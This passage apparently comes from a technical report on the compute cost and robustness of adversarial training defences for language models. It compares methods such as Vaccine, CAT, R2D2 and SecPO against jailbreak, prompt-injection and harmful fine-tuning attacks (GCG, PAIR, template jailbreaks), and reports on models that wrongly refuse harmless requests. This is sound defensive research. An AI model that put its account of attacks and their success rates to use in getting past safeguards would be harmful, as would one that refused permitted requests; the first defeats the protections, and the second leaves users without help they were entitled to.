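The argument for skipping the early phase assumes that training starts from random weights. Gupta and colleagues found early perturbations useless because the weights were still far from their final values, and Ye and colleagues save computation while the network learns basic features. Alignment starts from a language model that has already learned its features, and the weights may move much less, so perturbing early in alignment may not be wasted. The argument is still encouraging in one respect, because alignment is itself a late phase of a much longer training process.

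The image experiments also test the model as soon as training ends. Harmful fine-tuning adds thousands of ordinary training steps after alignment, and SAM lost much of its benefit when ordinary training followed it. If embedding perturbation behaves the same way, a model perturbed only late in alignment could score well when alignment ends and still have little protection after a customer's fine-tuning. Tests of late perturbation against harmful fine-tuning therefore have to evaluate the model after that fine-tuning.

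### Perturbing a share of each batch

Perturbing one-tenth of every batch takes as much arithmetic as perturbing every tenth batch in full, but it may save less time. Because of the GPU's fixed overhead, a search on one example out of five could take nearly as long as a search on all five. Peak memory doesn't fall, because the training pass still covers the whole batch.

The two schemes also train the model differently. With a share q of each batch perturbed, every update reduces

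(1 − q) · (loss on ordinary examples) + q · (loss on perturbed examples)

so there are no long gaps in which to forget. The ordinary examples also dilute the large gradients that perturbed ones can produce, which makes sudden large AdamW updates less likely.

The program could also choose which examples to perturb instead of drawing them at random. ESAM, a SAM variant, updates the model using only the training data that contributes most to sharpness. An embedding defence could similarly search for perturbations only on the examples where the last perturbation raised the loss most, though it would then rarely check the others.

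Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, varied the share of training text that was altered. They fine-tuned six code-writing models on one unaltered dataset and 32 altered ones, producing 198 fine-tuned models, and used 16 of the datasets to test how large the altered share should be. The alterations included typing errors, synonyms and rephrased sentences. Across the whole study, training on altered text usually reduced the loss of performance on altered prompts by about 4% to 6%. It also usually lowered the rate of correct programs on the first try by 1% to 3%, although performance sometimes improved.

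These alterations follow fixed rules and need no gradient, so altering more of the data adds almost no computation. Applying adversarial embedding shifts to more of the data requires more search passes and makes training harder, because each shift targets the current model's weaknesses. The best share of data to alter may therefore differ between rewritten text and embedding shifts. The study also fixed its alterations in advance and mentions schedules that change during training only as a possible extension.

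A small amount of adversarial training can make attacks on a language model much less successful. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) defends against prompt injection with small trained modules that edit the hidden embeddings of untrusted text, so that the model reads the text without following instructions in it. The modules have 49 million parameters, and the underlying model, Qwen3.5-9B, stays frozen. A text attack by an attacker with access to the weights succeeded on 36 of 50 test items before adversarial training and on 7 after 300 steps of it.

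That drop of 58 percentage points is about seven standard errors, far too large to be explained by which test items happened to be chosen. But the comparison is between some adversarial training and none, so it can't show whether fewer attacked examples would have worked as well, or whether the same number would have worked better spread over the original training.

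## Making each perturbation cheaper

Besides lengthening the interval τ, a training program can reduce the relative compute, 1 + Kc/τ, by taking fewer inner steps (K), using less compute for each search pass (c), or adding a shift that needs no search. The model can then still train under a perturbation at every step, with no stretches of ordinary training in which to forget. However, a search that uses less compute may find weaker shifts.

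### Embedding search compared with text search

The largest saving comes from searching over embeddings instead of text. R2D2 (Mazeika et al., 2024) trains on text attacks from GCG, keeping a pool of attack strings and improving them with five GCG steps per update. Each GCG step takes 513 forward passes, nearly all of them to test candidate token swaps, so one update takes 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), from Xhonneux and colleagues, searches over embeddings in ten inner steps, which take ten forward and ten backward passes in total. They also tested CAPO, a variant with a different loss that needs no ordinary conversation data.

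| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to attack one example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Examples per batch | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Attacked examples per batch | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Training steps | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes in the whole run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per training step | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

At these speeds, R2D2's run would take 36 days on one A100, and CAT's would take 42 minutes. Xhonneux and colleagues report a 299-fold saving, which is the ratio of R2D2's total to CAPO's. The ratio of R2D2's total to CAT's is 708.

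Part of that gap arises because R2D2 attacks 64,000 examples over its run and CAT only 6,240. The ratio per example, about 128, is a fairer measure of the search itself. The total for R2D2 may also be too high, because it assumes an attack update at every training step, whereas Xhonneux et al. describe R2D2 as updating its attacks only every k steps. He et al. used a version of R2D2 that builds its pool in a few rounds, and on two smaller classifiers they estimate that it takes only five to six times as much arithmetic as latent adversarial training (LAT).

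The more compute-intensive search did not protect against a wider range of attacks. The table shows attack success rates on 40 harmful requests for the chat model Zephyr-7B. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request.

| Training | GCG (%) | AutoDAN (%) | PAIR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 75 | 60 | 87.5 |
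| R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 |

R2D2 stops GCG, the attack it trained on, but PAIR still succeeds against it 60% of the time. (The paper's text gives 40%, but CAT's 10% is more than three standard errors below either figure.) On GCG, R2D2 and CAT differ by two requests out of 40, which could easily be chance.

R2D2's model also refused more than half of 40 harmless requests, including "Tell me a story", while CAT's answered nearly all of them. The gap was smaller on 5,700 exam questions asked in chat form, where R2D2's model refused 308 and CAT's refused 217.

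On Mistral-7B, CAT reduced PAIR's success rate only from 90% to 77.5%, and on Phi-3-mini it left the rate at 40%, while CAPO reduced it to zero. Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest using the first as a proxy for the second. But their p-value of 0.0075 matches a correlation computed from only four models.

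### Where embedding search falls short

He and colleagues found that text search protects far better than training on shifted vectors on PasswordMatch, an artificial classification task. Its inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long, and the attacker appends ten more. GCG succeeded against 4% of examples after R2D2 training and 88% after LAT. On spam detection, where the inputs are longer, the figures were 11% and 29%. They attribute the gap on PasswordMatch to training on shifted vectors transferring poorly when the attacker's text is about as long as the prompt.

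Embedding search also proved ineffective against prompt injection when Chen and colleagues tried it while developing SecPO, their defence against injected instructions. They used the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, which was faster than text search. Small shifts to existing tokens may not prepare a model for an injected instruction, which is new text with its own meaning. This explanation is a guess, because the same objection applies to GCG's appended strings, and CAT does work against those.

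MixAT covers both cases by adding some text attacks to embedding training, with a similar running time. SecPO uses text search instead of embedding perturbations and makes it computationally practical. For each training example, an attacker model proposes eight rewordings of the injected instruction, the model in training answers them all, and a judge model scores the answers. The program keeps the best rewording and repeats this for 30 rounds, for a total of 240 attempts.

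With 19,157 training examples, that comes to about 4.6 million attempts. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. Chen and colleagues reject gradient-based text attacks as too slow because the fastest take about a GPU-minute per example. At that rate, the same dataset would take 319 GPU-hours, only slightly more than their own method. Their 288 GPU-hours also exclude the attacker and judge models, which ran on rented servers.

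However, text attacks can be reused to train a different model, unlike embedding shifts, which are lists of numbers that make sense only in one model's vector space. Chen and colleagues saved the injections found against Llama-3.1-8B and trained the larger Qwen3.6-27B on them in 56 GPU-hours, with no new search. The table compares the results with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains on simple fixed injections. All three test attacks differ from the one used in training.

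| Test attack | Llama, Meta-SecAlign (%) | Llama, SecPO with fresh attacks (%) | Qwen, Meta-SecAlign (%) | Qwen, SecPO with stored attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 89.1 | 12.3 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| TAP | 84.6 | 12.2 | 90.1 | 12.5 |
| PISmith | 95.1 | 7.0 | 94.0 | 1.8 |

The stored attacks work about as well on Qwen as the fresh ones did on Llama. The compute used to find an attack can therefore be shared across several training runs, which a longer interval does not allow.

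Some of the improvement required no search. Meta-SecAlign's loss (direct preference optimisation, or DPO) raises the probability of a safe answer relative to an unsafe one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the undefended model. That copy receives the same injected text and is vulnerable to it, so the loss pulls the model being trained towards unsafe behaviour. SecPO instead gives the frozen copy the text without the injection.

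For each example, only the gradient's size can change, not its direction. Suppose the injection moves the frozen copy's preference towards the unsafe answer by 40 units of log-probability, and the loss multiplies log-probabilities by 0.1. The model's margin in favour of the safe answer then drops by 4, say from 2 to −2, and the example's weight in the update rises about sevenfold, from 0.12 to 0.88. Examples on which the injection has no effect keep their old weight.

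Chen and colleagues found that training on strong attacks reduced attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and that the new loss reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

### Ten inner steps or one

The obvious way to reduce computation in embedding search is to take fewer inner steps. Xhonneux and colleagues say that ten steps make training about ten times as long, which fits the formula for a search on every example. Their own methods, CAT and CAPO, need less. CAT attacks only 8 of the 64 examples in a batch, and the others are ordinary conversations that preserve the model's usefulness. A training step takes 72 forward-backward pairs without the search and 152 with it, or 2.1 times as many. CAPO attacks the whole batch but trains on two answers per example, so its multiple is 6.

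With one inner step, the multiples would fall to 1.1 for CAT and 1.5 for CAPO. The reduction would be large for CAPO but modest for CAT, which already avoids most of the overhead by attacking only an eighth of each batch.

Xhonneux and colleagues tried CAPO with a single step on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, making the step as long as the whole perturbation budget and keeping all other settings the same.

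| Training | GCG success (%) | Change in MMLU score | Change in ARC-Easy score | Change in ARC-Challenge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | – | – | – |
| CAPO, ten inner steps | 17.5 | −1.4 | −2.6 | −4.4 |
| CAPO, one inner step | 7.5 | −2.5 | −4.6 | −5.0 |
| Same loss, no perturbation | 67.5 | −0.1 | +9.4 | +10.7 |

One-step training did better against GCG by four requests out of 40, a difference of only 1.4 standard errors. It lost slightly more on MMLU and the two ARC sets, which are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. The perturbation is essential, because training with the same loss but no perturbation left GCG nearly as successful as before (last row).

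A search that uses less compute could weaken the defence by finding a smaller rise in the loss. In Fu and Wang's theory of embedding training, protection grows with the perturbation budget. A search that finds only 80% of the possible rise acts roughly like a full search with 80% of the budget. If this were the only problem, a larger budget would fix it, though the straight-line approximation would become less reliable.

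### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also fail abruptly. Some image classifiers trained this way have lost their robustness to multi-step attacks within a short stretch of training, while still resisting the one-step perturbations used in training. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting.

It happens because the one-step rule assumes a straight line and always spends the whole budget. The model can satisfy the training objective by bending the loss surface so that the loss is low at the end of the step and high partway along it. Suppose the loss along the gradient direction is

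L(δ) = 1 + 16δ(0.5 − δ)

and the budget is 0.5. At δ = 0 the loss is 1 and the slope is 8, so the straight-line estimate for a full step is 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5. The true loss at δ = 0.5 is 1, the same as with no shift, and the training program sees nothing to correct. At δ = 0.25, however, the loss is 2. An attacker who takes steps of 0.1 and recomputes the gradient each time ends up moving back and forth between 0.2 and 0.3, where the loss is 1.96. A ten-step search during training would find the same weakness.

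The language-model results show no catastrophic overfitting, but they don't test for it directly. GCG had little success against the one-step Gemma model, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments with text classifiers, one inner step protected about as well as five even after 30 epochs. Both results come from attacks that change the text, whereas catastrophic overfitting appears under a multi-step attack on the vectors that training perturbs. A model could in principle overfit in this way without becoming much easier to attack through text, and the protection measured with text attacks might then disappear under a slightly different attack.

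A direct check is to run a ten-step search on the current batch every hundred training steps and compare its loss with the loss from the one-step shift. If the ten-step loss suddenly rises far above the one-step loss, the one-step search no longer finds damaging shifts. The check needs little computation. With c = 1, it adds an average of 10/100, or a tenth of an ordinary step, to each training step.

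### Shifts that need no search

Random noise requires no search passes, so training with it takes about as much compute as ordinary training. But a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. In n dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√n, or 1/64 for an embedding with 4,096 numbers. If a gradient-based shift raises the loss by 2.5, a random shift of equal length changes it by about 0.04 and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. Matching the effect of the gradient-based shift would take a random vector 64 times as long, which would obscure the token's meaning.

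This fits Huang and colleagues' poor results when they replaced Vaccine's shifts with noise. Noise does better when the aim is accuracy on ordinary data, as in Zuo and colleagues' language-understanding tests.

ReFAT, a defence against jailbreaks, avoids the search by using knowledge of how chat models refuse. The average hidden embedding of harmful requests differs from that of harmless ones, and the difference gives a direction associated with refusal. Removing that direction from a hidden embedding imitates what a successful jailbreak does, and ReFAT trains the model to refuse anyway. If r is the direction, scaled to length 1, the altered embedding is

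h′ = h − (h · r) r

For h = (2, 4) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the product h · r is 4.4, so h′ = (2 − 2.64, 4 − 3.52) = (−0.64, 0.48), which is perpendicular to r. Every example uses the same r, and the calculation takes almost no time.

The model changes during training, so the program has to recompute r now and then. This requires only forward passes, which each take a third of the arithmetic of an ordinary training pass in full fine-tuning. For example, computing r from 64 prompts every ten steps, with training batches of 32, would add about 7% to the training compute. A one-step search at every training step adds 67% to 100%.

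ReFAT's shortcut applies to fewer problems than a gradient search because it requires a single known direction that controls the behaviour. No such direction is available for a sentiment classifier under word substitution. The model could also learn to refuse through another mechanism that removing the direction doesn't affect but an attacker can still disable. Recomputing r should partly address this if the new mechanism also contributes to the average difference between harmful and harmless requests.

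### Perturbing fewer layers

Vaccine shifts the hidden embeddings at all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B. Liu and colleagues tried shifting only the earliest layers and varied the number. The harmful score was lowest, at 14.60, with about 20 layers, and rose to 23.75 with all 32. Shifting the last dozen layers seemed to make the defence worse. The gradient on harmful examples was also smaller in those layers.

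Targeted Vaccine (T-Vaccine) builds on this:

1. Every K steps, run a batch of harmful examples through the model and measure the length of the gradient at each layer. (K here is an interval, not a number of inner steps.)
2. Divide each length by the sum over all layers to get that layer's sampling probability.
3. At every training step, draw eight layers with these probabilities and freeze the rest.
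4. Run Vaccine's two forward-backward pairs, but add shifts only at the eight layers and change only their weights.

On Llama-2-7B with 10% harmful fine-tuning data, T-Vaccine scored 14.97 and Vaccine scored 23.75. T-Vaccine's peak memory during alignment was 23.45 GB, 31.5% less than Vaccine's 34.25 GB and low enough to fit on a 24 GB consumer card.

The memory saving comes almost entirely from freezing layers. Ordinary alignment took 33.76 GB in the same test, so Vaccine's perturbation adds only 0.49 GB, and perturbing fewer layers could save no more than that. The other 10.3 GB of the saving comes from training eight layers at a time instead of 32, which can be done without any perturbation.

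T-Vaccine should save much less time than memory. Every step still needs two forward passes through the whole model and two backward passes down to the lowest sampled layer. The lowest of eight randomly drawn layers is on average around layer 2 if they come from the first 20 layers, and around layer 4 if they come from all 32. Each backward pass therefore runs through about nine-tenths of the model. Freezing a layer removes the weight gradients for its LoRA adapter, but these are a small part of the arithmetic. A T-Vaccine step should take nearly as long as a Vaccine step, or about twice as long as an ordinary step.

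Shifting only the last layers would save time, because the early layers' output is the same in both forward passes and the program could reuse it. However, shifts in the last layers appeared to do harm.

Recalculating the probabilities takes very little time. Liu and colleagues do it every 200 steps in a run of 4,000, which adds about 20 passes to the run's 8,000. They tested six intervals from 100 to 600 steps and interpreted the results as a trade-off between safety and accuracy. But the harmful scores ranged only from 14.57 to 16.97, a gap of about one standard error of the difference, and did not rise or fall steadily with the interval.

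It is less clear that sampling layers improves protection. T-Vaccine's score fell from 19.76 to 10.56 when the perturbation budget ρ rose from 4 to 5. Scores at neighboring budgets were between 14.77 and 16.57, so this looks like variation between training runs, not an effect of the budget. The 9.2-point drop is as large as the difference between shifting 20 layers and shifting 32.

T-Vaccine beat Vaccine at every share of harmful data and on three customer tasks. These comparisons may not be independent, because they could all start from the same aligned Llama model, in which case a lucky alignment run would improve every score. Results on other models are better evidence. T-Vaccine lowered the harmful score by 8.6 points on Gemma-2-2B, but by less than a point on Vicuna-7B and Qwen2-7B, where Vaccine's score was already under 5.

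The comparison also changes several things at once. If the gradients of the perturbed layers are equally long, T-Vaccine's ρ = 3 over eight layers shifts each one by about 1.06 (3/√8), while Vaccine's ρ = 2 over 32 layers shifts each by about 0.35 (2/√32). T-Vaccine also needs 200 harmful examples, which Vaccine does not, and it trains a different set of layers at each step. A run that froze layers in the same way but added no shifts would show how much of the improvement comes from the perturbation.

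### Searching on a smaller model

A search pass takes less compute on a smaller copy of the model. He et al. make this copy by removing neurons from the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that follow attention in each layer and hold about two-thirds of the layer's weights. They search for the perturbation on the smaller copy, then apply it when training the full model.

The choice of which neurons to remove matters a great deal. Each neuron's score is the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, summed over a small set of training examples. A neuron scores highly only if it is both active and able to change the loss. GCG succeeded on 33% of examples against Pythia-1.4B trained on film reviews after the lowest-scoring 25% of neurons were removed. When a random 25% were removed instead, it succeeded on 95%, about as often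 as with no defence.

Their theory helps explain this by bounding the loss that the surrogate's search misses. That loss is at most proportional to a total over the search steps, where each step adds the square root of a sum of squares over the missing neurons. Removing a quarter of the neurons at random leaves out, on average, a quarter of the sum of squares over all neurons, and so about half of its square root. Removing the same number of neurons with the smallest products leaves out much less.

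There is little room to prune further. Removing half the neurons raised GCG's success rate to 89%. On spam detection, removing 25% lowered the rate from 26% to 8%, but removing 50% raised it to 76%. He et al. suggest that light pruning removes irrelevant neurons, leaving a cleaner search direction. That is possible, but on film reviews the same pruning raised the rate from 26% to 33%, so a defender can't count on light pruning to help.

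The full method, LAT-ReFT, also freezes the model's original weights and trains a small module that edits the hidden embeddings at one layer, a technique called representation fine-tuning (ReFT). The module has at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model. The GCG attack succeeded on 61% of examples when the module edited only the last token and on 26% when it edited the last 20. The table gives GCG's success rate on film reviews and the estimated arithmetic per training step, in trillions of operations.

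| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: success (%) | Arithmetic | Qwen2.5-3B: success (%) | Arithmetic | Pythia-1.4B: success (%) | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 58 | 3,750.4 | 35 | 331.2 | 19 | 161.7 |
| CAT | 8 | 184.5 | 35 | 75.9 | 19 | 32.2 |
| LAT | 2 | 167.0 | 10 | 66.4 | 14 | 28.6 |
| LAT-ReFT with surrogate | 15 | 139.8 | 26 | 39.2 | 33 | 19.6 |

LAT-ReFT needs 16% to 41% less arithmetic than LAT, but GCG attacks succeed against it more often on all three models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. On Qwen2.5-3B, random-suffix attacks succeeded 38% of the time against LAT-ReFT and 6% against LAT. He et al. call the loss of robustness moderate, which seems too mild when 2.4 to 7.5 times as many GCG attacks succeed against LAT-ReFT as against LAT.

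On Pythia-1.4B, switching to ReFT cut LAT's arithmetic by about 15% and raised GCG's success rate from 14% to 26%. Searching on the surrogate cut the remaining arithmetic by another 20% and raised the success rate to 33%. With 100 test examples, that seven-point rise is only about one standard error.

Cutting the search from eight inner steps to six would save about as much computation as the pruned surrogate, and it is a much simpler change. The published estimate implies that pruning reduced the computation for the eight-step search by about 25%, though the true saving may be smaller, since a quarter of the MLP neurons accounts for only about a sixth of the model's weights. In Xhonneux and colleagues' ablation, one step did about as well as ten, which suggests that dropping two steps would reduce robustness only slightly. A surrogate would be worth the trouble only if it protected the model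 better than a shorter search that used the same amount of computation.

### One inner step always or ten inner steps rarely

We can compare these options using the formula for computational overhead. The table starts from a ten-step search on every example at every training step, with c = 1, and changes one setting at a time.

| Search | Calculation | Cost in ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ten inner steps at every step | 1 + 10 | 11 |
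| The same on a surrogate 25% cheaper to run | 1 + 10 × 0.75 | 8.5 |
| Ten inner steps on an eighth of each batch | 1 + 10/8 | 2.25 |
| Ten inner steps at every tenth step | 1 + 10/10 | 2 |
| One inner step at every step | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Random noise | 1 | 1 |

Running ten inner search steps at every tenth training step takes exactly as much computation as running one at every training step. This is true for any c, because both schemes run one search pass per training step on average. But over 20,000 training steps with batches of five, the one-step scheme trains on 100,000 perturbed examples, counting repeats, and the ten-step scheme trains on 10,000.

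If a one-step shift raises the loss by 2.5 at every training step, a ten-step shift used a tenth as often would have to raise it by 25 to produce the same average increase. An increase that large is unlikely, because both shifts are limited to the same size. The one-step shift is already optimal where the loss is linear, so extra steps help only where the loss surface curves. In Yang and colleagues' text classifiers, one-step and multi-step shifts were very similar.

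Averages may understate the value of a few very damaging perturbations, and the ten-step scheme also protects against catastrophic overfitting. It may do better with large perturbation budgets, where the loss surface curves more, and in defences like CAT, whose search must make the model produce a specific harmful answer. For the small budgets usual in language models, the evidence on balance favours one inner step at every training step.

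In the closest experiments, Huang and colleagues varied the interval between searches but always took one inner step, while Xhonneux and colleagues varied the number of inner steps but searched at every training step. A direct comparison would train two models with the same data and learning rates, each using twice the compute of ordinary training, then attack both with text and with a multi-step embedding search. A third run could take ten inner steps at every hundredth training step and one at all others. Each training step would then use the compute of 2.09 ordinary steps on average, instead of 2, and the run would show whether an occasional thorough search is enough to prevent a collapse.

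## Measuring training cost against robustness

A method that halves the overhead of adversarial training is an improvement only if the model stays about as robust. Robustness is harder to measure than overhead because the result depends on the attack, who judges the answers, and how many prompts the test contains.

### What each benchmark measures

Huang and colleagues compute their harmful score using test prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and answers with safety labels. The model answers these prompts after the customer's fine-tuning, so the score measures whether its safety training survived the change to its weights. It doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks, because the prompts are plain requests. The score also counts all unsafe answers equally, including one that recommended a shock collar for a disobedient dog.

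The alignment examples, harmful fine-tuning examples and test instructions all come from BeaverTails. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that a model looks more robust when its training and test data are similar, so protection may be weaker on unfamiliar requests.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with an image. An attack method writes prompts for each behaviour, the target model answers, and a classifier built on Llama 2 13B judges whether the attack succeeded. An attack can count as successful even if the answer would not work, such as a keylogger script with a bug. The benchmark therefore measures whether the model complies, which is the right measure for a refusal defence, but it doesn't measure how much damage the answer could do. It also doesn't cover harmful fine-tuning.

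AdvBench is an older list of harmful requests from the researchers who developed GCG. Early studies often scored replies by substring matching, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal phrase, so even gibberish can count as a success. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the reply alone could change such a success rate by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens. In a short test, one of them used a search engine to find answers to 10 of 20 sampled AdvBench requests, so many successes on AdvBench give an attacker little new information.

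Word-substitution tests need no judge because the correct label is already known. The score is accuracy on the altered text. It relies on the altered text keeping its meaning, and it does not measure how a model handles dangerous requests. Yang and colleagues' film-review classifier, for example, was right 95.0% of the time on ordinary text and 70.8% of the time on text altered by TextFooler. This corresponds to an attack success rate of (95.0 − 70.8)/95.0, or 25%.

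That 25% is not comparable to a 25% success rate on HarmBench, because the two tests give the attacker different access, define failure differently and divide by different totals. A harmful score of 48 was a good result for Vaccine after harmful fine-tuning, but if GCG succeeded 48% of the time against a model trained with CAT, the defence would have largely failed. Any comparison of perturbation intervals therefore has to stay within one benchmark at a time.

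Even within a benchmark, results are comparable only if small details match. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on the chat template, the filter for forbidden tokens and the numerical precision. Without a system message, it was 47%.

The number of attempts also has to match. If every attempt has a 5% chance of success, the attack succeeds on 5% of requests with one attempt and on 40% with ten. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, show that rankings can change as well. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the prompt did worse than a rival on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. They estimate the success rate after N attempts from a smaller number n:

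1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α

ASR is the attack success rate, and α depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. α is small when many requests almost never succeed. Suppose two models, one with α = 0.4 and the other with α = 0.1, both have an ASR of 60% after 100 attempts. The formula predicts that after 1,000 attempts the ASR will be 84% for the first and 68% for the second. Feng and colleagues used results from 100 attempts to predict the ASR after 1,000, with an average error of 1.25 or 1.66 points (the paper gives both figures), compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

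### How the judge changes the score

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with 6,642 human labels. One judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged all of these answers as harmful, but by the paper's counts, people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. The text gives the share as 78%, but 22% is consistent with its report that most ratings fell at the harmless end of the scale. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unmodified requests.

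Published success rates may be more reliable than this sample suggests, because people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. That leaves out plain refusals, which judges presumably get right. The sample also can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, but it does show that judges are least accurate on the answers most likely to decide a close comparison.

The paper corrects the success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. If a judge flags 60% of one model's answers with a precision of 0.5 and 45% of another's with a precision of 0.8, the corrected rates are 30% and 36%, so the order reverses. In one of the paper's tests, the attack with the highest uncorrected success rate had the lowest after correction. That attack sampled many answers and kept the one most likely to be harmful, which gave the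 judge many chances to make a mistake.

A judge with the same error rates for every model mainly shrinks the measured differences between them. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful answers and 20% of harmless ones. If one model gives harmful answers to 50% of prompts and another to 44%, the measured rates are 55.0% and 50.8%, so the gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.2. If the judge's error rates differ between models, it can also create a gap where none exists. For example, if both models have a true rate of 50%, flagging 24% of one model's harmless answers instead of 20% raises that model's measured rate by 2 points.

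Such differences are common. Beyer and colleagues had two widely used judges label more than 5 million answers and found that the gap between them varied by up to 25% with the attack and up to 24% with the model. Adversarial training can change how a model phrases its answers, and neither judge may have seen the new phrasing before. *A Coin Flip for Safety* does not test models with such defences. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that the wording of the judge's instructions matters too. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting at least two judges and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new defence. In an interval experiment, that check should cover every interval, and the person doing it shouldn't know which model wrote which answer.

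### Models that are safe because they are useless

A model that refuses everything or can't form a sentence gets an excellent safety score. When Huang and colleagues replaced Vaccine's shifts with strong random noise, the harmful score was 16.6, far below Vaccine's 49.0, but accuracy on the sentiment task was 46.6%, about the same as guessing between positive and negative.

Tests of task accuracy detect this failure but can miss wrongful refusals. Mazeika and colleagues tested their R2D2 model on MT-Bench, a general conversation test. It scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for a similar model, and they concluded that the training had preserved general performance. Xhonneux and colleagues later found that an R2D2 model refused more than half of 40 harmless requests.

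Detecting wrongful refusals requires harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest, one of the standard sets, includes "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?", and a larger set called CoCoNot has 1,306 similar prompts. Each prompt needs only one answer and no attack, so this part of the evaluation takes little computation. Beyer and colleagues argue that every evaluation of a defence should report wrongful refusals alongside safety, but few do. Both measures matter when choosing a perturbation interval, because a longer interval might weaken protection but also reduce wrongful refusals.

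### Measuring robustness by the attacker's compute

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (June 2026) proposed measuring robustness by how much computation an attacker needs. A success rate after ten queries doesn't distinguish a model that fails on the first query from one that fails on the tenth. They count the arithmetic of every attack step, including any second model that writes the prompts, and plot the share of successful attacks against the average computation spent per prompt. Their main summary figure, compute to 50% risk, is the computation at which half of the attacks have succeeded. A higher figure means a more robust model.

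Ten models were tested with GCG, PAIR and a template attack that wraps the request in stock jailbreak text. The table gives some of the results on 200 HarmBench behaviours, with compute in trillions of operations.

| Model | Attack | Success within ten steps (%) | Compute to 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | GCG | 100 | 59.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | Template | 100 | 9.2 |
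| Qwen2.5 0.5B | GCG | 99 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GCG | 73 | 399.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Template | 99 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Template | 94 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | GCG | 36 | Not reached |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | GCG | 67 | 189.0 |

On the first model, both attacks always succeed, but GCG needs 6.4 times as much compute as the other attack. Success rates alone don't measure this difference. The full curves for two models can also cross. Under PAIR, the safety-trained Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is less robust than Qwen3-4B when the attacker has little compute and more robust when the attacker has a lot, so which model looks better at a single budget depends on the budget chosen.

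GCG needs 20 times as much compute against the 7B model as against the 0.5B model, but each pass through the larger model takes about 14 times as much arithmetic. Most of the increase would therefore occur even if the attack succeeded on both models after the same number of steps, so the comparison is less informative about robustness than it looks.

The absolute figures also don't match the paper's accounting, which includes the judge's computation. An 8-billion-parameter judge reading about 2,000 tokens takes about 32 trillion operations for one verdict, already four times the published total for the template attack on the smallest model. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including judge errors and the absence of attacks adapted to each defence.

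In an interval experiment, all the models have the same size, so for any one attack, compute to 50% risk would mostly reflect the number of attack steps. The measure would be more useful for comparing attacks, for instance to find out whether a longer interval leaves a model vulnerable to templates that need little compute while it still resists GCG. A similar measure for harmful fine-tuning could count the fine-tuning steps an attacker needs before the harmful score passes a chosen level. That level would have to be well above 50 for models like Huang and colleagues' ordinary Llama-2-7B, which scored 48.6 after fine-tuning on harmless data alone.

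### An experiment on perturbation frequency

A sound test of Vaccine's interval would train models at τ = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, with everything else the same. It would also train two models with ordinary alignment, one for the same number of steps and one for the same total compute as τ = 1. At the speeds in the original interval experiment, a 20,000-step run at τ = 1 takes as long as about 38,500 ordinary steps. If the longer ordinary run protects equally well, the benefit came from the extra training, not the perturbation. The test could also run τ = 10 for the same total time, about 35,000 steps, to see whether a longer run with less frequent searches protects better than a shorter one with a search at every step.

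The experimenters should tune the perturbation budget ρ separately for each interval, using prompts that are not in the final test. HarmBench sets aside 100 of its behaviours for this purpose.

The evaluation then uses the same test prompts and attacks for every model, and some of the attacks should be stronger than any used in training. A stronger harmful fine-tuning attack uses a higher learning rate, more steps and a larger share of harmful data. A stronger continuous attack uses a search with many inner steps, which would expose catastrophic overfitting. Text attacks such as GCG and PAIR test whether the protection extends to real prompts.

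The cost report should list the hardware, the number of forward-backward passes, the measured time and the peak memory. These figures should come from a log, not from estimates. Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 for 500 steps in 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or about 920 GPU-seconds per step. In their comparison, Xhonneux and colleagues give 1,568 GPU-seconds per step for 2,000 steps, which is nearly seven times as much GPU time in total.

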